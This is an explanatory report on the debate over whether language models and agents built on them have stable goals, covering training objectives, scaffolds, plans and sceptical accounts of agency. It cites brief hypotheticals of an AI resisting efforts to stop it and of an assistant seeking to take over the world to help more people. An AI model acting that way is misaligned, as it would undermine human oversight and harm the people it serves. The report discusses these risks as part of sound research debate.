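# Can a text predictor have stable goals? The debate over agency in language models and the reply "agent is as agent does"

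## How a language model produces text, and what would count as a goal

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do the programs that developers call agents, which browse the web, write and run code or operate other software with little supervision. Developers first train these networks to predict text, and many people infer from this that the resulting systems cannot want, plan or pursue anything. The usual reply, which this report calls "agent is as agent does", is that a system that keeps steering towards an outcome is an agent for every purpose that matters, whatever is inside it.

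The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use the same words differently. Someone who says "the AI" wants something may mean the network, the helpful persona it portrays, or a whole program with memory and tools. By "wants" they may mean anything from a tendency in behaviour to a particular state inside the machine.

### From a text to the next token

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another layer that processes each position separately. After the last block, the network converts the vector for the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then draws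 one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the network produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Take the opening "She wanted to win, so she", with made-up probabilities:

| Step | Text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wanted to win, so she | trained 0.40, practised 0.25, cheated 0.05, all others 0.30 | trained |
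| 2 | She wanted to win, so she trained | every 0.50, harder 0.20, for 0.10, all others 0.20 | every |
| 3 | She wanted to win, so she trained every | day 0.70, morning 0.15, night 0.05, all others 0.10 | day |

The chance of getting exactly these three tokens is the product 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70, or 0.14. In general, if *c* is the opening text and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ are the tokens that follow, then

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *c*, *x*₁, *x*₂).

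Each factor depends on the tokens already drawn. The first draw would be "cheated" one time in twenty, and the sentence would then continue differently. Developers can restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, or have the software always take the top one, but in either case the network itself outputs the list of probabilities.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that agents built on language models are agents in the normal sense, partly because of this randomness, since the same request can produce different answers on different occasions. This reason is weaker than it first seems, because differently worded answers can lead to much the same outcome, as "trained every day" and "practised each morning" do. Random sampling is evidence against a stable goal only where the outcomes vary as well as the wording.

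The text so far and a store of internal activity called the key-value cache carry over from one step to the next. For every token it processes, the network computes "key" vectors, which index the information at that position, and "value" vectors, which hold the information. At a later token, it forms a query, matches it against the stored keys, and mixes the best-matching values into its current calculation. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links feeding the prediction at token 101 (8 attention heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers.

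The text and the weights together determine what the cache contains, though, so it is not a private memory alongside the text. When a service moves a conversation to another server, it usually leaves the cache behind, and the new server recomputes it from the transcript. With the same weights, the result is almost identical. The cache does hold this content in a processed form that the text alone lacks.

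The weights are the numbers that training has set, billions of them in a large model, and they do not change in ordinary use. Each conversation therefore starts from the same network, with no record of earlier ones unless software adds it to the input. Test-time training is an exception, because it lets a system keep adapting while it carries out a task. Chai and Railton (2025) mention recent advances in this technique in *Agency in Humans and AI*.

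### Training and scaffolds

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a vast body of existing text. At each position, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The network picks up whatever regularities help with prediction, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Chai and Railton note that its layered structure lets it hold higher-order patterns that function somewhat like categories.

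In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This rewards the model for results, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching a given text. The later stages of training also make the helpful assistant the model's default speaker.

A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that feeds its outputs back to it, runs its tools and stores its notes. When the model writes a search request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the network again. Chai and Railton describe an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, it might check what is showing, read reviews, consider what it has learned about the user's tastes and then buy the ticket. At every step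 the network still produces a list of probabilities for the next token, but the scaffold turns some of the resulting text into actions, such as the purchase.

### Who or what would have the goal

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists what may lie beneath the single name and single "I" that a user sees: weights, retrieved memories, system prompts, safety classifiers, tool routers, several model calls, and software to coordinate them. The paper concludes that anyone who infers a mental state from a system's report has to specify which candidate is supposed to have that state. This rule is useful well beyond the paper's subject, consciousness.

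There are three main candidates for what might have goals. The first is the network, which is the trained model itself. The second is the character, which is the speaker that the model's text portrays, such as a chat assistant with a name and a manner. The third is the whole system, which is the model together with its prompt, scaffold, tools and stored text.

A character and the system that produces it can have an aim that the underlying network lacks. Suppose a telephone company deploys an assistant called Nora and writes in the prompt that Nora should talk customers out of cancelling. Nora then has the aim of keeping customers, in the way that a character in a play has aims, and the whole system steers conversations towards that outcome. The same network would help people cancel just as fluently if it were given a different prompt. If an engineer deletes the line about cancelling, the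 aim disappears from the system without any change in the weights.

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the network": the weights, which are the same in every conversation, and one run of the network on one conversation. The distinction matters because a goal that arises halfway through a conversation cannot be in the weights, which have not changed. Beckmann and Butlin think the single run is the strongest of the candidates that earlier writers proposed, because attention links its successive steps so richly, and they add two candidates that include the persona. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users deal with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether the beliefs and desires are genuine. He ties these quasi-agents to the memory thread of a conversation instead of to a model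 or a piece of hardware.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that the persisting character in a conversation, whether companion or assistant, is an illusion, because one step of the conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only a textual record to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character emerges in the exchange between user and model, so a change of server need not break it. They claim only that this is plausible, and only if having mental states just means being efficiently predictable in terms of them. Someone who rejects that premise can accept their description of conversations and still deny that the character wants anything.

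### Behavioural goals, inner goals and plans

Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps tending towards one outcome when circumstances change or obstacles appear. Chai and Railton contrast a robotic vacuum cleaner, which maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up, with a speck of dust that a draught blows around the same room. The two may trace similar paths, but the robot's behaviour is best explained by its use of information about the room to get a task done, whereas the speck goes where the air pushes it. To attribute a goal on grounds like these, an observer only needs to see how something behaves under different conditions.

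An inner goal is a state inside a system that represents an outcome and that the system uses to choose actions to bring it about. Saying that a system has an inner goal is a claim about its mechanism, and it can be tested. If an experimenter changed the state to represent a different outcome, the system's actions should change to match. A system may also have an inner goal that its behaviour doesn't reveal, for instance because it is too incompetent to get close to the outcome.

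The contrast comes from an older debate in philosophy. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which credits a system with beliefs and goals if they reliably predict what it does, against Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause action. Choosing between the two is unusually difficult when the system is a language model, because it learns from text by people who have goals and constantly talk about them. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that the better models became at mimicking human language, the more readily people would see them as more human-like than they are. For the same reason, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* does not treat apparent goal pursuit in a model's text as evidence of a goal, and looks instead for a corresponding state in the network's computations. This caution is reasonable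 for what a model writes about its aims, but less clearly so for what an agent does with its tools over several hours, because even an imitation of persistence would have to get past real obstacles.

A goal is an outcome, and a plan is a sequence of steps towards it that the agent chooses and keeps until there is reason to revise them. Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans of this kind, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the idea into an outline design for an artificial agent. One of their examples is a person who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but leaves open which route to take and which card to pay with. Having decided, she stops weighing up everything else she might do, rules out options that clash with the errand, and thinks about the means she hasn't settled. If the shop is shut,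 she may drop this plan and go to the library instead, still with the goal of getting the book.

Bratman gives plans this standing because deliberation takes time. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) makes resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find the tickets more expensive than expected. He might choose the concert if he started afresh, yet it can be reasonable for him to go in without reopening the question, because thinking again takes time and effort and other arrangements depend on the decision. He is obliged to reconsider if he comes to believe that he cannot go. Bratman and colleagues accordingly give their artificial agent an override mechanism, which triggers reconsideration of a plan when something important enough happens. Stability in this sense means reconsidering in response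 to the right changes, because an agent that reopened its plans at every surprise would get little use from them, and one that never did so would carry on regardless of events.

The same paper distinguishes plans that an agent has adopted from recipes that it merely knows about. This distinction matters for language models because a chatbot can write out a numbered plan for almost anything, and what it has written is only a recipe. Whether the system has adopted the plan depends on whether its later steps follow it, and whether it drops the plan when a relevant fact changes but keeps it when an irrelevant one does. The sampling loop only feeds the written plan into the next calculation as more text, so any influence the plan has on later steps must come from what the network learned in training or from a scaffold that enforces it.

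### How long a goal has to last

A stable goal persists over some period, and the shortest period that matters here is a single reply. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2025 experiment in which Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Claude's line ended in "rabbit", and researchers found internal activity representing that word before Claude began the line. The text and the cache are enough to sustain such an aim. If a different model took over after the first two words of the line, it would receive those words but not the internal activity, and might well end the line with "habit" instead.

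A task can take hundreds of calls to the network, and the record may outgrow what the network can take in at once, so the scaffold has to cut or summarise it. The goal then survives only if the text that states it survives and the network keeps acting on it. Perrier and Bennett point out that a truncated or altered history can lose or reverse earlier decisions, and they conclude that any apparent persistence comes from how the text is handled, not from the model. Their conclusion seems right for the network but is weaker for the whole system, which includes the notes and the software that keeps them. A forgetful person can still finish a job by working from a notebook. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for gradual departure from an assigned goal during a task.

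The most demanding span covers different prompts, including new conversations, other wordings and unrelated tasks. Apart from standing instructions and saved memories, these share only the model's weights, so a goal that persisted across them without such aids would be the strongest candidate for a goal of the network itself. Perrier and Bennett expect the least stability here, because small changes in wording can greatly change the output. Stability over one span is poor evidence of stability over another. An agent might pursue an assigned target for ten hours but have no preference that outlasts the prompt, while a chatbot that declines to write phishing emails in every new conversation might lose track of a long task within minutes.

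### The dispute

Sceptics hold that an apparent goal in a language model is a pattern in text. They say the network reproduces this pattern because people with goals wrote its training data, and that a change of prompt can remove it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems genuinely have the forms of agency people ascribe to them. Opponents answer that if a system gets round obstacles to reach an outcome, people must predict it, and if necessary stop it, in the same way whether or not its goal is "genuine". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of philosophical accounts, including Fodor's, though it concedes that a theory requiring an inner constitution like the human one may not allow this. The parties disagree about whether agency requires an inner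 goal, and those who think it does disagree about whether language models contain one that lasts.

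## The argument from training: can learning to predict produce goals?

The most common case against goals in language models starts from how developers make them. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), for example, describes a chatbot's answer as pattern matching, in contrast to reasoning towards a goal that someone has specified. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next token of existing text.
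2. That text was already fixed, so training never rewarded the model for changing anything in the world.
3. A network acquires only what its training rewards.
4. Therefore nothing in the model pursues outcomes.

Sceptics usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The premise about fixed text is correct. The other two are doubtful, one because developers have changed their methods and the other because it was never a safe assumption.

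### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, a quantity that engineers call the loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a training text made up of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and with θ standing for all the weights, the loss is

L(θ) = −[log P(*x*₁; θ) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁; θ) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁; θ)].

Each token adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower its probability was. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates this with the opening "Elephants don't play". A network with random weights might rank "purple" or "Fodor" highest, while the training text continues with "chess". If the network gives "chess" a probability of 1 in 100,000, the word adds about 11.5 to the loss. At a probability of one half, it adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

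The tokens in this formula come from the document and stay the same whatever the network outputs. Only the probabilities depend on θ. If the network assigns a high probability to "purple" where the document has "chess", its loss increases, but its input at the next position is still "Elephants don't play chess", because training uses the document's words and not the network's guesses. A network that found simple sentences easier to predict couldn't lower its loss by steering the document towards them. No term in the sum rewards the network for influencing later text, because it has no such influence during pretraining.

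Errors on later tokens do affect earlier calculations, though. Attention lets the network use its calculations from position 10 at position 50, so training also adjusts those calculations to make them useful forty tokens later. Pretraining can therefore reward preparing for later text, such as the end of a rhyme, and researchers have found planning of this kind inside models. During pretraining, however, the network cannot alter the text it prepares for.

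Training also works against some goals. If a network favoured chess wherever it could, it would give chess words too much probability in recipes and court reports. Its loss would rise, and training would weaken the tendency. A goal could survive training only if it did little harm to the predictions. This supports the sceptics, but the training text is full of people who want things, and a network that tracks what a speaker wants will predict the speaker's words better. The simulator account, which treats the network as a player of many characters, starts from this observation.

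### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers once trained language models on prediction alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, give GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 as examples in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Current models go through further training stages, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe in a 2025 version of their paper. Some stages still train the network to imitate, for example by matching an example summary of an article. Others use reinforcement learning, with people rating the model's own answers.

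For mathematics and programming, developers may train a second network to score each step of the model's reasoning, or they may have the model write several chains of reasoning for one problem and reward each according to how it compares with the others. Barandiaran and Almendros credit the second method with the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training therefore no longer rewards prediction alone, although Chai and Railton, in their revision of July 2026, still call most current AI systems "essentially token-prediction machines". Their description does fit the form of the output.

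The difference shows in the mathematics. Let *c* be the prompt, *y* a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ that the model itself produces, and R(*c*, *y*) the score that a person or program gives to the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected score,

J(θ) = E[R(*c*, *y*)] = Σ P(*y* | *c*; θ) × R(*c*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every sequence the model might produce. In the simplest method, the weights change in the direction

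∇J(θ) = E[R(*c*, *y*) × (∇log P(*y*₁ | *c*; θ) + … + ∇log P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁; θ))].

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest, so each term in the inner brackets points towards making one of the tokens more probable. The score multiplies every term, so a result that arrives only after the last token also affects the probability of the first. Developers commonly subtract an average score beforehand, so that better-than-average sequences become more likely and worse ones less likely. Since the model now continues from its own tokens, an early token can raise the score by leading to a better continuation. If the sequence includes tool calls, the score can also depend on events outside the text, such as whether a program runs.

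A simplified example shows how far apart the two objectives can be. A programming agent can begin a repair either by running the existing tests or by editing the code straight away. Suppose that programmers in the pretraining text run the tests first 20% of the time, and that the agent's repair works 90% of the time if it runs them first and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to running the tests first. For this choice, the expected pretraining loss is

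−0.2 log *q* − 0.8 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.2. The success rates do not appear in it. With a score of 1 for a working repair and 0 for a failure, the expected score under reinforcement learning is

0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*,

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. Here the frequency in the human text has disappeared, and only the results count.

So training does now reward models for the results of their actions, but that doesn't show that a trained model has an inner goal. The agent in the example would get full reward for a fixed habit of running the tests first, whether or not it internally represented a working program as the outcome to aim for. A single habit is less adequate when tasks vary, because what works in one fails in another, but a large collection of habits might still do well.

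The effect of training also depends on how much of the model's activity each score covers. When raters judge single replies, training credits a token only for what follows in the same reply, so it does little to directly encourage goals about what the user does tomorrow. When a task with hundreds of actions gets one score at the end, all of them share the credit. When each reasoning step gets its own score, a sound step can earn a reward even if the solution fails.

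Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the change with a dirty joke. ChatGPT may be able to predict that the most likely last word is a swear word, but it will often steer the joke to another punchline because training has taught it not to swear. This shows that a model's output can depart from its best prediction of human text. It is weaker evidence that the model has a goal, because a general tendency to avoid certain words would explain much of this behavior. A better example would be a model that changed the set-up several sentences earlier so that the joke could end without swearing.

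AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Chai and Railton discuss, is the extreme case. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and its developers say it played better as they removed human input. A network trained only to predict human chess moves would reproduce common blunders about as often as people make them, but nothing in AlphaZero's training encouraged this. Language models fall between the two because they go through both kinds of training.

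### What shaped a system and what the system does

The remaining premise is that a network acquires only what its training rewards. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this kind of reasoning in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks sceptics confuse levels of optimisation by mistaking a description of the process that shaped a system for a description of what the system does. Evolution shaped people by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a maths problem need not be thinking about either, and a monk uses a brain that evolved for reproduction to choose celibacy.

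Alexander's scheme places predictive coding below evolution. This theory in neuroscience holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. If it is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models are, yet they can still do arithmetic. Alexander also describes a study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on curves winding through six dimensions, and compares them by what amounts to rotating the curves. The loss rewarded correct line breaks but did not specify this method.

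Alexander calls the comparison with evolution "slightly off", because in his scheme evolution corresponds to the companies that design AI systems, and predictive coding to next-token prediction. A more serious mismatch concerns goals. Evolution favours animals for what their behaviour brings about, such as finding food or raising young, so it is much more like reinforcement learning than pretraining. Predictive coding happens in an animal that can turn its head and change what it sees next. Neither is an example of something that learned only to predict fixed records and ended up wanting things. Alexander is defending the claim that models think, and doesn't argue that they want anything. The monk does show that a system's aims can differ from the criterion that shaped it, so a language model with goals wouldn't necessarily have the goal of predicting text.

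Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the difficulty of the task. They suggest that somewhere on the internet is a transcript of a student asking a physics professor a question, which the professor thinks about in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a network has to predict the silent thoughts, which depend on what the professor knows and how the professor understands the question. A network that could do this for answers new to the world would have to be capable of new reasoning about physics, at least as good as the professor's. This claim is conditional, and a network can reduce its loss a good deal by getting the professor's style right and the physics wrong. But getting both right would reduce its loss further, so training pushes in that direction.

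The same reasoning applies to goals. To predict the next offer from a seller who is hiding her lowest price, it helps to represent what she wants. But a system can represent a goal without having it, just as a detective can work out a burglar's plan without wanting to steal anything. The comparison is less reassuring when a scaffold acts on a model's predictions, because the model's prediction of the burglar's next move may then become the next tool call, while the detective never carries out the plan. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* describes intelligence as involving statistical modelling of the future, including one's own future actions. When a system acts by sampling from its own predictions, predicting an action is nearly the same as choosing it.

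Yudkowsky and Soares go further, and think it likely that training on prediction alone would eventually make a network steer. One of their reasons is that it would have to direct its attention to the most relevant parts of a hard prediction problem. That seems plausible, but the network would then be steering its own calculation rather than the world. Their other reason is that the best way to predict the world is often to act on it, as scientists do when they run experiments. That is true of scientists, but a network pretrained on fixed text has no chance to run an experiment, and the loss does not reward it for trying.

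These replies show that the training objective doesn't determine which internal process a model uses. Many different processes could produce the same predictions, so sceptics can't infer from the loss function that a model lacks goals. Their opponents need more evidence than the difficulty of prediction or the use of reinforcement learning to show that it has them. Training history is still evidence of what is likely, since extensive reward for finishing long tasks makes a model more likely to persist in them than pretraining alone would. Finding out whether it does persist, and by what means, requires examining its behaviour and internal workings.

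### Scepticism that does not depend on prediction

Some sceptics would not be persuaded by these arguments, because their objection isn't about the training objective. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents if minds are systems for processing information about the world, but they reject that view of minds as too liberal. They also criticise dismissing the models as stupid statistical machines, because doing so leads people to overlook the technology's risks and uses. Their own standard comes from embodied and enactive theories of mind, which explain cognition through the activity of a living body in its surroundings.

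On this standard, an agent regulates its interactions with the environment to keep itself going. The model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It meets the individuality condition because it separates itself from its surroundings by making its own membrane and chemistry. It meets the normativity condition because it can break down, which makes some chemicals good for it and others bad without anyone deciding so. It also changes course and absorbs the sugar through its own activity, rather than drifting into it on a current. Barandiaran and Almendros call this interactional asymmetry, meaning that the agent is the source of the interaction.

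They judge that a language model clearly fails on individuality. People build and maintain it, and it's unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the mathematical operations, or the hardware, which could run any other program. The best reply is to ask why pursuing a goal should require producing oneself. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and includes cells, organisms and social groups. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents and holding someone liable for them, defines agents by their tendency to bring about particular states of affairs. On either definition, a system that depends on people for electricity and repairs could qualify. It's still hard to say which system is the agent, but that is a reason to describe the candidate more carefully, not evidence that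 there isn't one.

The objection from normativity is harder to answer. ChatGPT isn't in danger of breaking down when it does badly, its loss function comes from outside, and Barandiaran and Almendros add that it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. This last point is weaker now, since they also report that developers build self-evaluation into reasoning models. The deeper objection is that the system has nothing at stake. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly set the end goals of AI systems, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless car, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. An employee can likewise stubbornly pursue a target that a manager has set. Barandiaran and Almendros could respond that the employee has a life and an identity to which the job matters. That difference is real, but it concerns where the goal comes from and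 why it matters to its owner, and a goal can persist through obstacles without a satisfactory answer to either question.

Barandiaran and Almendros concede most on interactional asymmetry, one of their conditions for agency. They picture a prompt pushing the model, which then rolls downhill to its next output. But the model's output and the scaffold's notes feed into the next step, so the system partly reshapes the slope as it goes. They compare the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories but, by their account, uses notes and photographs to regain the agency that amnesia took from him. A model with a scaffold may gain something similar, although Leonard, unlike the model, has a living body. They leave it as an open empirical question whether such systems can at least operate "as if" they were genuine agents. A model that is not an autonomous agent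 in their sense might therefore still show stable goal-directed behaviour.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a standard for agency that deliberately requires neither life nor consciousness. They hold that every autonomous system is goal-directed in that it pursues goals its designer gave it, but that an agent must also develop new goals from what it has individually learned and done. Three factors shape this development: the history the agent can draw on, the range of things it can do (which must be able to change), and its environment. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may go on to try cracking other objects. An octopus that has found hunting alongside certain fish useful may look for fish the next time it hunts.

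Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil test this standard on two systems from 2023. Coscientist, which uses GPT-4 to plan and run chemical experiments, falls short because it has a fixed set of four modules and starts afresh after each experiment. The other system is a simulated town whose inhabitants are controlled by language models. Each inhabitant begins with a paragraph describing its character, then stores its experiences, periodically summarises them and makes daily plans. When the researchers prompted one inhabitant, Isabella Rodriguez, to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom passed on the invitation, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that these inhabitants fit their model within the simulation. The town's creators were more cautious, comparing the characters to animated Disney figures without genuine agency.

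The best reply to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil is therefore that software can meet their demand. They largely grant this themselves, and even expected that bots meeting it might exist by the time their paper appeared. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* makes the bolder claim that "agentic" AI systems already generate, rank and modify their own objectives in response to feedback. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as a new objective. A programming agent that decides to repair a broken test before finishing its task has adopted a new sub-goal, but its end goal is still the one the user gave it. Chai and Railton think that current systems are mostly limited to choosing sub-goals of this kind. But the octopus's search for fish is also a means to an older end, catching prey, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can't demand new ends without losing one of their own examples.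 Their requirement also differs from stability, since an agent that never formed a goal of its own might still keep an assigned one, and an agent that kept forming new goals might drop it.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes feedback. His *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes agents as organisms that nature has built to work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in a given situation, and check whether their behaviour is working. His *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) recommends that AI researchers study the increasingly complex forms of agency that evolved on the way to humans. An unsigned summary of the second paper, Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, says he contrasts a thermostat with a language model. In this account, the thermostat is goal-directed in a very simple way because it compares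 the room's temperature with a target and acts to close the gap, while the language model is stimulus-driven because it responds to a prompt but has no target to compare the world with.

If the summary is accurate, Tomasello's standard conflicts with those of the other sceptics. A thermostat has no stake in the temperature and never develops a new goal, so it would fail the tests of Barandiaran and Almendros and of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, but it has the kind of feedback that Tomasello requires. Whoever turns the dial sets its target, so an assigned goal is enough under his standard.

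This makes it easier to reply to Tomasello, because a scaffold can supply the missing feedback. A programming agent, for example, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code, repeating until the tests pass. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the idea behind this reply to Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who held that a system is goal-directed if it is structured to sense the gap between its current state and a target and act to reduce it. By that measure, a single run of the network is stimulus-driven, but the whole system is goal-directed because it uses the test results to bring the code closer to passing. According to the summary, Tomasello himself allows that AI systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might become goal-directed.

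He also writes, in a passage that the blog emptywheel quotes in *free will agency and evolution* (2023), that scientists infer agency in animals when an organism acts flexibly towards its goal in situations that are new to it. A fixed response to each stimulus doesn't qualify. Researchers can apply that test to a language model with tools, and it is more demanding than checking whether the software contains a feedback loop. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, objects that joining modules for perception, planning and action doesn't guarantee robust goal-directed behaviour. Its example is an agent that nobody could trust to submit a grant application on a government website. The example reflects the limits of earlier systems, but the objection doesn't depend on any one task. A programming agent has to interpret its target again at every step, and it can get the target wrong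 in far more ways than a thermostat can. The thermostat's setting stays on the dial, and the device can respond to it in only one way.

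## The argument from role play: one network, many characters

Another sceptical argument is that a language model's text can express goals, but those goals don't belong to the network. Hamlet wants revenge, but the network that writes his next speech will write his uncle's just as readily. On this view, an assistant with firm aims is another character the network can play, and the network has no aims of its own.

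### The network as a rule for continuing text

The best-known version is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus that the AI company Conjecture published three months before ChatGPT appeared. Janus compares a network trained on prediction to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a falling rock and a fox chasing a rabbit, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, the network supplies a rule for how text continues and the prompt supplies a starting state. Agents appear only among the things the rule produces. Janus calls the network the simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra.

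The comparison is meant to stop readers from inferring a model's goals from those of a character it writes. If one student fails an exam and another passes it, nobody concludes that the laws of physics both know and don't know the answers, though the same laws govern both students. Likewise, if a model plots a smuggling route when its prompt describes a smuggler, the plot is evidence of that character's aim, and a prompt about a customs officer would have produced the opposite aim. Janus generalises this into a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. The model can also write events that defeat every character's aims. For example, a villain's scheme may collapse through pride because such stories tend to go that way.

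Janus had seen no evidence of an agent behind the characters, even one that only wants to predict text well. Janus argues that such an agent would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself, and resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting. Pretraining on fixed text encourages none of this, so the agent is an extra hypothesis. The argument is persuasive for a network that has only been pretrained. Even then, Janus calls the network a simulator only insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that training has really produced a predictor and not a system with some other aim. Anyone who suspects another aim will dispute that this condition holds.

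Scott Alexander brought the essay to a wider audience in early 2023 on Astral Codex Ten, and stated its conclusion more bluntly: "GPT just genuinely isn't an agent." He wrote that a person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might call a librarian at Oxford and ask what was in it, but GPT never would, even if it could explain how to make the call. He didn't expect GPT-4 or GPT-5 to be different. He was right about prediction alone, but developers have since added reinforcement learning and tools, and an agent built with them might well email the librarian if a user asked about the manuscript. Alexander already saw danger in a simulator that successfully simulates an agent, such as an assistant, trained to be helpful, that wants to take over the world in order to help more people.

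### Predicting an author's words from the author's goals

Janus's essay leaves open how a network continues a character's speech so plausibly. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed an answer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from Bratman's picture of agency, in which people form intentions in the light of their beliefs and desires and then act on them. Writing is one such action, so a network can predict an author's words better by working backwards to the beliefs and desires behind them. After a sentence claiming that swedes are sentient, the likeliest continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would think. If *h* stands for a hypothesis about the author, then

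P(next words | text) = Σ P(*h* | text) × P(next words | *h*, text),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its articles come from authors who believe a set of propositions A, one third from authors who believe a different set B, and one third from authors who believe both sets, even though they contradict each other. If the sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both would open an article with four propositions from A only one time in sixteen, and an author who believes only B never would. After such an opening, the chance that the author believes only A is 1/(1 + 1/16), or about 94%, and an ideal predictor would give a probability of about 97% to the next proposition also being from A.

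Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network of an older design on them, without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote A articles 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent view of its toy world, and Andreas says it clearly wasn't an agent with something to communicate, but it could be made to write like any one of its authors.

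The evidence from real text is patchier. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity showed with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a laboratory beaker to make it represent an empty one, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. These results concern an attitude and a belief; for goals, Andreas relies on a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. This is the weakest of his cases, because it shows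 that the answers changed but doesn't identify any state inside the network that represents the professor's aim.

Andreas acknowledges that the models were limited. One wrote that a woman had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother used to make it for her as a child. The models could take in only a few thousand tokens, had trouble with negation, and lacked long-term memory and a robust way to plan. He describes their internal representations of belief and intention as narrow and suited to particular tasks.

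Even so, his proposal complicates the division between a network without goals and characters with them. A state in the network that represents what the speaker wants and steers the speaker's words would be close to an inner goal. But it may last only while the network is portraying that speaker, so it need not be stable.

### Twenty questions

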